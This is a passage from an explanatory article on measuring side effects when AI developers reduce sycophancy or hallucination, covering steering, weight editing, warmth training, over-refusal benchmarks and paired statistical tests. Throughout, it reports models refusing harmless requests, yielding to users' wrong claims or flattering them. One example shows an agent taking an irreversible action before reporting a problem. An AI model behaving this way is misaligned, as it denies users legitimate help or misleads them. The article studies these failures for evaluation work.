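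Whether Sonnet 5 was wrong to accept them depends on the standard. Shapira and colleagues judge an update by the evidence the model had at the time, so believing a reliable textbook can be reasonable even when the textbook is mistaken. Ma and colleagues avoid this problem by giving the model only evidence that supports the right answer. A developer needs both kinds of test, since real sources sometimes contain errors.

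Instructions not to be sycophantic mentioned only the user, but they also made models less likely to adopt suggestions from credible sources, as the theory predicts. Across the frontier models, the reductions for users and sources had a correlation of 0.87.

The usual explanation of sycophancy is that training on human ratings teaches models to seek approval. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) cites a study of 17 models in which alignment tuning increased sycophancy. If a model were calculating how to please the user, it should defer less when the user can't see its answer. Shapira and colleagues told models either that the user would see the answer and could respond, or that only a private grader would see it. The user's wrong suggestion had about the same effect in both conditions.

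The models had noticed the instruction. The researchers tested this with a control task in which the models chose between "RELAY", which earned points only if the user received the reply, and "SAFE", which earned a fixed number of points either way. They also asked the models directly who would see the reply.

This is good evidence that the model does not tailor each answer to its audience, but weaker evidence against a habit learned from human ratings, which could persist without an audience. The prompts in both conditions said that only factual correctness would affect the score, so neither gave the model a reason to seek approval.

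Other results favour the updating account because models gave the user's claims less weight than other sources, the reverse of what we should see if they were mainly pleasing the user. Models adopted the same wrong answer more often when it came from an expert or textbook than when it came from the user, and more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a credible source suggested different wrong answers, models that changed their answer usually switched to the source's. Ma and colleagues found that all four of their models corrected fewer errors when the evidence appeared as the user's own claim.

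But models followed an unsupported claim more often when it came from the user than when it came from a friend or another uninvolved person. The two accounts are compatible if training on human ratings teaches a model to give users' claims too much weight, and the model then processes those claims like other information.

### Removing sycophancy weights also reduced useful updating

Shapira and colleagues tested their account further by setting 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open models, out of billions. For a weight $w$ and a loss $\ell$, which is low when the model finds a reply likely, removing the weight changes the loss by roughly

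$$-w\,\frac{\partial \ell}{\partial w}$$

They calculated this for 512 sycophantic replies and looked for weights whose removal would make those replies less likely. They excluded the weights that mattered most for ordinary questions and instructions. None of the examples used to choose the weights involved an expert, textbook or other outside source.

When users objected to a correct answer, Llama-3.1-8B gave in 48.6% of the time, down from 84.7%, and Qwen2.5-7B gave in 14.8% of the time, down from 38.1%. Removing random weights of similar size had almost no effect. Scores on twelve other tests mostly stayed within 4 points of the originals.

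The table shows useful updating, measured by how far a suggestion moved the model towards the suggested answer, in log-odds. A shift of 3 would raise an answer's probability from 50% to about 95%.

| Suggestion | Llama-3.1-8B | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answer from the user | 5.59 → 3.63 | 16.37 → 9.42 |
| Right answer from a reliable source | 6.14 → 2.86 | 24.86 → 18.72 |

In Llama, the edit reduced the influence of the user's wrong answers by 35%, but it also reduced useful updating by 53%. The trade-off was better in Qwen, where the influence of wrong answers fell by 42% and useful updating fell by 25%.

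The researchers also repeated the selection using only examples in which the model followed a reliable source. About a third of the 1,000 chosen weights were the same as before. When they instead repeated the original selection with new examples of sycophancy, 70% to 85% were the same. Sycophancy and following a reliable source therefore seem to depend on some of the same weights, but not all, so more selective methods may be possible.

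### Sycophancy is several behaviours

The edit that made the models yield less did not make them less flattering. Llama gave overly positive feedback on users' work about as often after the edit (49.9%) as before (49.4%), and Qwen gave it more often, rising from 42.2% to 47.9%. Excessive updating can't easily explain flattery, because a model can praise a bad poem without revising a factual answer.

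*Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues, 2025) separated three behaviours inside several models. Sycophantic agreement is agreeing with a user who claims that 18 − 12 is 5, while genuine agreement is agreeing with a user who says it is 6. The third behaviour is praise, such as telling the user "You are brilliant", whether or not the answer is right.

In the model's early layers, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. By layer 25 it fell to about 0.07. The direction for praise stayed nearly unrelated to both throughout. Adding one of the three directions to the activations changed the matching behaviour and left the other two almost unchanged.

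This seems to conflict with the overlap that Ma and colleagues found, but the two studies tested different things. Vennemeyer and colleagues used only questions whose answers the model already knew, so genuine agreement didn't require it to learn anything from the user, whereas warranted updating does. Their main experiment also increased sycophantic agreement from almost zero, so it doesn't show that steering can remove it from a model that yields often.

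Even two forms of factual sycophancy can respond differently to the same training. *Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) reports a reinforcement-learning method that reduced sycophancy by 15 to 17 points in five models when the user hinted at an answer in the question. When the user objected after the model had answered, the method reduced yielding by only 0 to 4 points. A developer should therefore check which behaviour a single "sycophancy score" measures before relying on it.

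### Less sycophancy doesn't reliably strengthen safety refusals

A model less eager to please may plausibly also refuse more harmful requests. *Less Sycophancy, Stronger Refusal?* tested this in three Qwen3.5 models. The method was like the preventative steering from the previous section, but used sycophantic training answers and a sycophancy direction. Sycophancy here meant excessive flattery and validation.

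Compared with ordinary fine-tuning on the same answers, the method reduced sycophancy in the largest model by 53.5 percentage points but raised its refusal of harmful requests by only 1.7 points. In the smallest model, sycophancy fell by 43 points and refusals by 7.1. Adding random directions could improve refusals just as much, so the largest model's small gain may be unrelated to sycophancy.

The results were more encouraging when the researchers added a line of praise, trust or disappointment to each harmful request and urged the model to comply. Ordinary fine-tuning on sycophantic answers had reduced refusals of these requests by 7.8, 25.3 and 27.7 points, from the smallest model to the largest. Selected versions trained with the sycophancy direction refused 17.6, 14.5 and 26.4 points more often than these models. The researchers chose some of the versions through exploratory changes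 to the training, so the gains may be smaller in a fresh test. The gains also came from repairing damage caused by deliberately sycophantic training, which is different from making a normal model safer.

A safety check should therefore include the same harmful requests with and without emotional pressure. Neither a lower sycophancy score nor a good result on plainly worded requests can replace that comparison.

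### Changing a model's manner can change its accuracy

Training a model's social behaviour can also affect its factuality. The preprint on warmth training mentioned in the introduction has since been published as *Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026). The published version reports that five models trained to sound warm had error rates 10 to 30 percentage points higher than the originals. The average increase on ordinary questions was 7.4 points.

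When users stated a wrong belief, the warm models had an error rate 11 points higher than the originals. Most of that gap also appeared when users stated no belief, so only about 4 points seem to come from extra deference. Sadness had a similar effect, widening the gap on questions without a stated belief from 7.4 to 11.9 points when users said they felt sad.

Ibrahim and colleagues also trained three of the models on the same conversations rewritten in a cold style. The changes in those models' error rates ranged from a 13-point drop to a 3-point rise, so fine-tuning on these conversations doesn't always cause the damage. *Empathy Is Not the Scapegoat for Declines in Factuality and Reliability* uses the unrewritten conversations as a control, which is still useful because a cold rewrite also changes the style and might improve accuracy by itself.

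The warm models refused harmful requests about as often as the originals, and four of the five kept their scores on tests of general knowledge and maths. Anyone relying on those checks would have missed most of the problem. A developer who changes a model's tone after making it more factual should repeat the factual tests, with some questions in which the user is upset or states a wrong belief.

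## Run one before-and-after evaluation

A developer can test the model before and after the intervention with the same set of items, covering all the behaviours described so far. This can catch side effects that a few standard tests would miss.

### Freeze everything except the intervention

Before the first run, the developer should record the model version, system prompt, decoding settings, document collection, safety filters and judge, then keep them fixed. The system prompt alone can change the results a great deal. *XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) tested Llama 2 on 250 harmless requests. The model fully refused 38% of them with its original system prompt and 14% without it. A developer who accidentally dropped that prompt while adding an intervention could wrongly credit the intervention with a 24-point drop in refusals.

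A safety prompt also increases refusals of harmless requests more in some models than in others. In *OR-Bench*, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2025) told several models to be both helpful and safe. GPT-3.5 Turbo's refusal rate rose by about 35 points on harmful requests and 55 points on harmless ones, while Mistral Large's rose by about 20 and 10 points.

With a hosted model, the evaluator also needs to check which model produced each reply. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article from DeepLearning.AI, describes how classifiers screened prompts to Claude Fable 5 for topics such as cybersecurity and biology. In Anthropic's apps, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answered flagged prompts, and the coding tool Claude Code recorded the switch only in a separate log. Flagged prompts sent through the API got a refusal instead. An evaluator who missed this could attribute replies to Fable 5 when it had never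 received the prompt.

It's worth running the unmodified model twice. If 40 of 1,000 replies switch between answer and refusal across those two runs, a similar number of switches after the intervention may be random variation.

### Decide which losses are acceptable

For each measure, the developer writes down a limit before seeing any results, such as "refusals of harmless requests may rise by at most 2 percentage points". The limit is easier to judge as a count. In a product that receives 10,000 harmless requests a day, a rise of 2 points means 200 more refusals a day.

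The intervention passes only if the whole 95% confidence interval for the loss lies below the limit. This is a *non-inferiority test*, which drug trials use to show that a new treatment isn't much worse than an old one. The developer has to show that the loss is below the limit, so they can't get a pass by running a test too small to detect harm.

Each measure also needs an opposite, because a useless model can score perfectly on one side.

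| Test | Opposite test | A model that passes only the first |
|---|---|---|
| Unanswerable questions | Questions the original model reliably answered | Abstains on everything |
| Harmful requests | Harmless requests that look alarming | Refuses everything |
| Unsupported objections to right answers | Good evidence against wrong answers | Never changes its answer |
| Share of claims in long answers that are true | Number of true, relevant claims | Writes one safe sentence |
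| Calibration error | How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | Gives its average accuracy as its confidence every time |
| Maths and general knowledge | Format instructions and open-ended writing | Does well in exams but writes poor replies |

A product that uses retrieval needs the first three pairs both with and without documents.

### Sweep the strength and match abstention rates

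Most interventions have a setting that controls their strength, such as the size of a steering vector, the penalty for a wrong answer or the share of "I don't know" examples in the training data. The developer should test several values, including zero.

Comparing methods at whatever strength their inventors chose can mislead, because one may simply abstain more. *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) deals with a similar problem by comparing steering methods at equal coherence. It searches for strengths that give a coherence score just above and just below 80, then interpolates between them. The same approach works for abstention. These are invented results per 100 questions:

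| Version | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 65 | 30 | 5 |
| Original model with a confidence cut-off | 61 | 19 | 20 |
| Intervention, weak | 64 | 21 | 15 |
| Intervention, strong | 62 | 13 | 25 |
| Intervention, interpolated | 63 | 17 | 20 |

The strong setting gives 17 fewer wrong answers than the original model. But at an abstention rate of 20%, the intervention gives only 2 fewer wrong answers and 2 more right ones than a simple cut-off. That gain may not be worth a new training run.

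Interpolation is riskier for side effects because they can change sharply between neighbouring settings, as harmful compliance did in the steering tests by Mahmoud and colleagues. The developer should therefore rerun every test at the exact strength chosen for the product.

Some methods can't be matched at the same level of hallucination. Tang and colleagues applied one kind of steering to the original models, which showed the unwanted traits 4% to 34% of the time, and the other during training on bad examples, which had raised those rates to between 89% and 100%. The two sweeps never reached the same range of hallucination rates, so we can't tell from them which method was safer at an equal level.

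### Add a control for each kind of intervention

For fine-tuning, the control is a second copy of the model trained on neutral data, with the same number of examples, similar example lengths and the same training settings. For abstention training, the neutral data can be the same questions with ordinary answers. Suppose refusals of harmless requests rise from 10% to 16% after factuality training, and from 10% to 14% in the control. About 4 of the 6 points probably come from fine-tuning itself, so rewording the factual examples is unlikely to remove them. Users will still experience the full 6-point rise, so the developer should compare that figure with the limit.

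A steering evaluation needs more than one random direction of equal size as a control. *Angular Steering* (2025), which rotates activations within a chosen plane, tested random planes on six models. Five barely changed, but Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct's behaviour changed erratically, so a developer who tried only one random direction on that model could have drawn almost any conclusion.

For retrieval, the control replaces the retrieved documents with irrelevant ones of equal length, in the same position and with the same instructions. If refusals change just as much with these documents, the cause is probably the longer prompt or its wording. Irrelevant documents can themselves make a model abstain needlessly, so a run with the retrieval instructions but no documents also helps.

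### What XSTest and OR-Bench measure

XSTest contains 250 harmless requests, 25 of each of ten types. Some use an alarming word innocently ("How do I kill a Python process?"), while others ask about history, video games or the private details of fictional characters. It also has 200 unsafe requests, which change a few words of the harmless ones, for example replacing "a Python process" with "a person".

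Röttger and colleagues labelled each reply by hand as full compliance, full refusal or partial refusal. Breaking refusals down by type of request is often more useful than counting the total. GPT-4 fully refused only 16 of the 250 harmless requests, and 13 of those asked for private details about fictional characters, a narrow fault that few users would notice.

XSTest defines a refusal as a reply in which the model says it can't answer, meaning that it won't, so factuality work needs an additional label for "I don't know".

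XSTest is also small, consists of single English questions, and is now too easy for many models. Cui and colleagues report that Llama-3-70B, released in 2024, already answered nearly all the harmless requests properly. Röttger and colleagues warn that XSTest can reveal a model's weaknesses but can't establish a general strength.

OR-Bench is much larger, with 80,000 harmless requests and a separate set of 600 harmful ones. To produce the harmless requests, Cui and colleagues had one language model write harmful requests and rewrite each as five harmless ones, then had three other models filter out any that were still harmful. Across 32 models, those that refused more of the harmful requests also tended to refuse more of the harmless ones, with a rank correlation of 0.89.

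The filter let through 16% of the prompts that experts labeled harmful. If 10% of the rewritten requests were harmful before filtering, about 1.8% of the final collection would be harmful, or about 1,400 of 80,000 requests. These are the requests a good model is most likely to refuse.

This matters most for OR-Bench-Hard-1K, a subset of about 1,000 requests that at least three large models had refused. Some of those refusals may have been right. Selecting requests this way also exaggerates how often the models used to select them over-refuse, as Cui and colleagues acknowledge. Claude 3 Opus refused 91% of the subset, while Llama-3.1-70B refused 3%.

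If a developer builds a hard set from their own model's refusals, some of those refusals will have happened by chance, and the model would answer the same requests if asked again. Over-refusal will therefore appear to fall even if the intervention does nothing. The developer can avoid this by selecting the requests using one run and taking the "before" figures from a new one.

### What SteeringControl measures

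The benchmark behind the steering results in an earlier section first appeared as *SteeringControl* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) and is now called SteeringSafety. It steers a model towards one goal, such as less hallucination, and measures what happens to everything else, using 18 datasets that cover nine areas. If $y_d$ is the score on dataset $d$ before steering and $y'_d$ the score afterwards, it calculates

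$$\text{effectiveness}=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{d\in T}\frac{y'_d-y_d}{1-y_d},\qquad \text{entanglement}=\sqrt{\frac{1}{|O|}\sum_{d\in O}(y'_d-y_d)^2}$$

where $T$ contains the datasets for the target behaviour and $O$ contains all the others. Effectiveness is the share of the possible improvement that steering achieved. For example, a rise from 40% to 55% covers 15 of the remaining 60 points, so it scores 0.25.

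Entanglement measures how large the side effects are, but not whether they are good or bad. If two of four other scores change by 10 points and two stay the same, entanglement is about 7 points whether the two changes are improvements or losses. A developer therefore has to look at the individual scores to see which they are.

Siu and colleagues' benchmark measures refusal only on harmful requests, so it can't detect over-refusal. It does include questions whose documents lack the answer, where the model should abstain. Models must answer immediately in at most 64 tokens, so the benchmark can't test reasoning models or the detail in long answers. Its sycophancy test measures uncritical agreement, but not whether the model still accepts good evidence.

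Newer benchmarks fill some of these gaps. *FaithSteer-BENCH* (2026) fixes the steering setting once, as a product would, then tests control, general ability and robustness under stress without retuning. For agents that use tools, *AgentAbstain* checks the record of actions as well as the final message, so it catches an agent that cancels a flight, finds that it can't book another, and only then reports a problem. No benchmark described here covers every row of the table of opposites, so a developer must combine several and add requests from the product's own users.

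### Calculate the interval from paired changes

Suppose a developer runs 1,000 harmless requests before and after an intervention. Let $u$ be the number that change from answered to refused, $v$ the number that change from refused to answered, and $n$ the total. The rise in refusals and its standard error are

$$d=\frac{u-v}{n},\qquad \text{SE}=\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{u+v-\frac{(u-v)^2}{n}}$$

and the 95% interval is roughly $d\pm1.96\,\text{SE}$. If 60 requests become refused and 30 become answered, the rise is 3.0 points and the standard error is 0.94 points, so the interval runs from about 1.15 to 4.85.

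The table applies a 2-point limit to this result and three others.

| Requests | Newly refused | Newly answered | Rise (95% interval) | Shows harm? | Passes the limit? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 60 | 30 | 3.0 (1.15 to 4.85) | Yes | No |
| 250 | 15 | 8 | 2.8 (−0.9 to 6.5) | No | No |
| 4,000 | 130 | 110 | 0.5 (−0.3 to 1.3) | No | Yes |
| 10,000 | 500 | 400 | 1.0 (0.4 to 1.6) | Yes | Yes |

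In the first row, the intervention causes some harm, because the whole interval is above zero. The true rise could be less than 2 points, but the intervention still fails because its developer can't show that it is. The second row has almost the same estimate, but its result is inconclusive. The last row shows real harm that the developer had decided to accept.

Pairing makes the test more precise. If the first model had refused 100 requests before and 130 after, treating the runs as separate samples would have given an interval of 3.0 plus or minus 2.8 percentage points.

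XSTest has 250 harmless requests, as in the second row. If about 9% of replies change in either direction, the margin is about 3.7 points even when the overall rise is zero, so XSTest alone can't test a 2-point limit. The evaluation would need about 1,800 requests to give an intervention with no true effect an 80% chance of passing, and about 7,000 if the true rise were 1 point.

The formula has three weaknesses:

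- It doesn't work well for rare events. If none of 600 harmful requests changes from refused to answered, the true rate of such changes could still be as high as about 0.5% (3 divided by 600).
- It assumes that the requests are independent. OR-Bench's are not, since up to five come from the same original, so the developer should resample whole groups when calculating the interval.
- It covers only the choice of requests. If the intervention involves training, another run could give a different model, so the developer should train at least two or three copies.

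### Allow for many comparisons

If an intervention has no side effects and is tested for 20 of them at the usual 5% level, there is a 64% chance that at least one will look significant, assuming the tests are independent. Tang and colleagues measured three safety scores at 13 intervention strengths for two traits and three models. Each of the 234 results comes from a single run and has no confidence interval. The large effects are convincing, but a small change at one strength could easily be noise.

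The simplest correction, called the Bonferroni correction, divides the significance level by the number of tests. With 20 tests and a significance level of 0.05, a result would need a p-value below 0.0025. Developers should use a correction like this before announcing that an intervention harms some behaviour.

Limits need no correction if an intervention has to pass every one, because adding more doesn't make it easier for a harmful intervention to pass. But each added limit makes a good intervention more likely to fail. With eight independent limits and an 80% chance of passing each, an intervention with no side effects would pass all eight only 17% of the time. It's better to have a few limits with large samples than dozens with small ones.

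Choosing the best-scoring of several strengths also favors strengths that scored well by chance. The developer should choose the strength using one half of the items and report results from the other half.

Developers still need to run several safety tests, because the tests can give conflicting results. When Tang and colleagues applied a sycophancy vector to Qwen2.5-14B, harmful compliance stayed at 48% on HarmBench and rose from 42% to 59% on the unsafe requests in XSTest. The StrongREJECT score fell from 67% to 61%, which would have looked like an improvement if it were the only test.

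### Check the judge's mistakes

Röttger and colleagues compared their hand labels with two automated methods: searching for phrases such as "I cannot" and asking GPT-4 to classify the responses. Their Llama 2 results show how each method would have measured the effect of removing the system prompt. The table counts full and partial refusals of harmless requests.

| Method | With system prompt | Without | Fall |
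|---|---|---|---|
| Hand labels | 59.6% | 29.6% | 30.0 points |
| Phrase search | 48.4% | 26.8% | 21.6 points |
| GPT-4 | 36.0% | 16.0% | 20.0 points |

All three methods show a change in the same direction, but the automated ones miss about a third of it. GPT-4 also declined to classify 11 replies from another model because they were so harmful.

Errors that differ between the two versions are worse, because they can show a change where there was none. Suppose a model refuses 10% of harmless requests both before and after training, and the judge catches all of these refusals. Training makes the model add more disclaimers, so the judge misclassifies 5% of ordinary answers as refusals, up from 2%. The measured refusal rate rises from 11.8% to 14.5%, almost as much as the 3-point rise in the example above.

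A person should therefore check every pair of replies whose labels differ, without knowing which version produced which reply. In the first example, that means only 90 pairs. They should also check a random sample of the pairs whose labels match, because a judge can make the same mistake twice and hide a real change.

### The same results can justify different decisions

Suppose a company tests a cautious version of its model for two products. One lets hospital staff look up drug information, and the other helps people brainstorm. The company wrote down these limits in advance:

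| Result (95% interval) | Limit for the medical tool | Limit for the brainstorming assistant |
|---|---|---|
| 15 fewer wrong answers per 100 (12.5 to 17.5) | At least 10 fewer: pass | At least 5 fewer: pass |
| 8 fewer right answers per 100 (5.9 to 10.1) | At most 12 fewer: pass | At most 3 fewer: fail |
| 3.0-point rise in harmless requests refused (1.15 to 4.85) | At most 5 points: pass | At most 2 points: fail |
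| 3 fewer useful ideas per open-ended reply (2.4 to 3.6) | No limit | At most 1 fewer: fail |
| No new compliance on 600 harmful requests (up to 0.5%) | At most 1 point: pass | At most 1 point: pass |

The company should adopt the cautious version for the medical tool. Staff who get no answer can open the reference book, but they may act on a wrong dose if the tool gives them one. The cautious version is better if a wrong answer does more than about half as much harm as a right answer does good, and a wrong dose probably does far more harm than that.

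The cautious version is a poor choice for the brainstorming assistant because it withholds ideas that users might want, and users can quickly discard bad ideas themselves. The company could instead apply the intervention only when a user asks a factual question, then test that arrangement as a new intervention.

These limits involve judgement, and another company might reasonably set a stricter one for medical refusals. Hospital staff ask many harmless questions that look alarming, such as what dose of a painkiller is fatal, and refusing to answer them might delay treatment. The tests should therefore include such questions from real staff.

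### A combined score can help after the limits

A single score makes it easy to rank many settings, and a well-designed one can't reward a useless model. *AgentAbstain* gives credit for a pair of tasks only if the agent carries out the one it should and abstains from the other. An agent that always acts or always refuses therefore scores zero. One that acts at random with probability $p$ gets both right with probability $p(1-p)$, which is at most 25%.

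The harmonic mean is another common choice. *Steer Like the LLM* reports it for AxBench, a steering benchmark that grades replies from 0 to 2 on the intended trait, fluency and relevance. Grades of 2, 2 and 0.5 have an ordinary average of 1.5 but a harmonic mean of 1.0, and a zero on any of the three grades makes the harmonic mean zero.

Even so, models that few developers would regard as equally good can get the same score. A model that scores 90% for factuality and 60% for safety has a harmonic mean of 72%, the same as a model that scores 72% on both.

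Ratios are worse, because they can favour an intervention that hardly works if its side effects are even smaller than its benefits. Siu and colleagues divide effectiveness by entanglement. One method for reducing bias scored above 7 on this ratio for two models, among the best results in the study, even though no bias method achieved as much as 20% of the possible improvement.

I would first rule out the settings that fail the limits, then use a combined score to choose among the rest. The score's weights should have a clear meaning, such as the penalty for a wrong answer, and the developer should publish the separate results alongside the score. Otherwise a large gain in accuracy could offset a rise in harmful compliance that nobody agreed to.

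### What system cards report

AI companies publish system cards, which describe how they tested a new model. A card would be most useful here if it gave rates of error, abstention, over-refusal and sycophancy for the same version of the model.

The summary of Anthropic's card for Claude Sonnet 5 covers three of these. Sonnet 5 hallucinated much less than Sonnet 4.6 and was much less sycophantic. In Claude Code, it refused malicious cybersecurity requests much more reliably, but it also refused legitimate ones more often. Developers need to know about such combinations, although the two models differ in too many ways for the comparison to show that one change caused another.

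Anthropic's cards also show how much a result can depend on the system prompt. Claude Opus 5 had among the lowest over-refusal rates of Anthropic's recent models, and it handled harmful requests better with the safety instructions used on claude.ai than with no system prompt. In the card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic reports very low over-refusal but some worse responses to discussions of suicide and self-harm. Changes to the claude.ai system prompt largely fixed this problem. Developers who write their own system prompts can't assume they will have the same effect.

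OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) and the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), both test hallucination on cases that users had flagged. These cases are realistic, but they aren't a random sample, so a developer can't use them to estimate how often the model makes mistakes in ordinary use. The Astra card's chapters on safety, hallucination and alignment have no sections named for abstention, over-refusal or sycophancy, though the tests of challenging prompts may partly cover these topics.

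Even "the same model version" can be ambiguous. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes the two as one underlying model, with stronger cybersecurity and biology safeguards on Fable. A refusal rate measured on Mythos may therefore not apply to Fable.

Model versions also change quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) appeared less than eleven weeks after the card for GPT-6 Astra. A developer who builds on a hosted model should keep the frozen test items and rerun them each time the provider changes the model, treating the new version as another intervention to evaluate.
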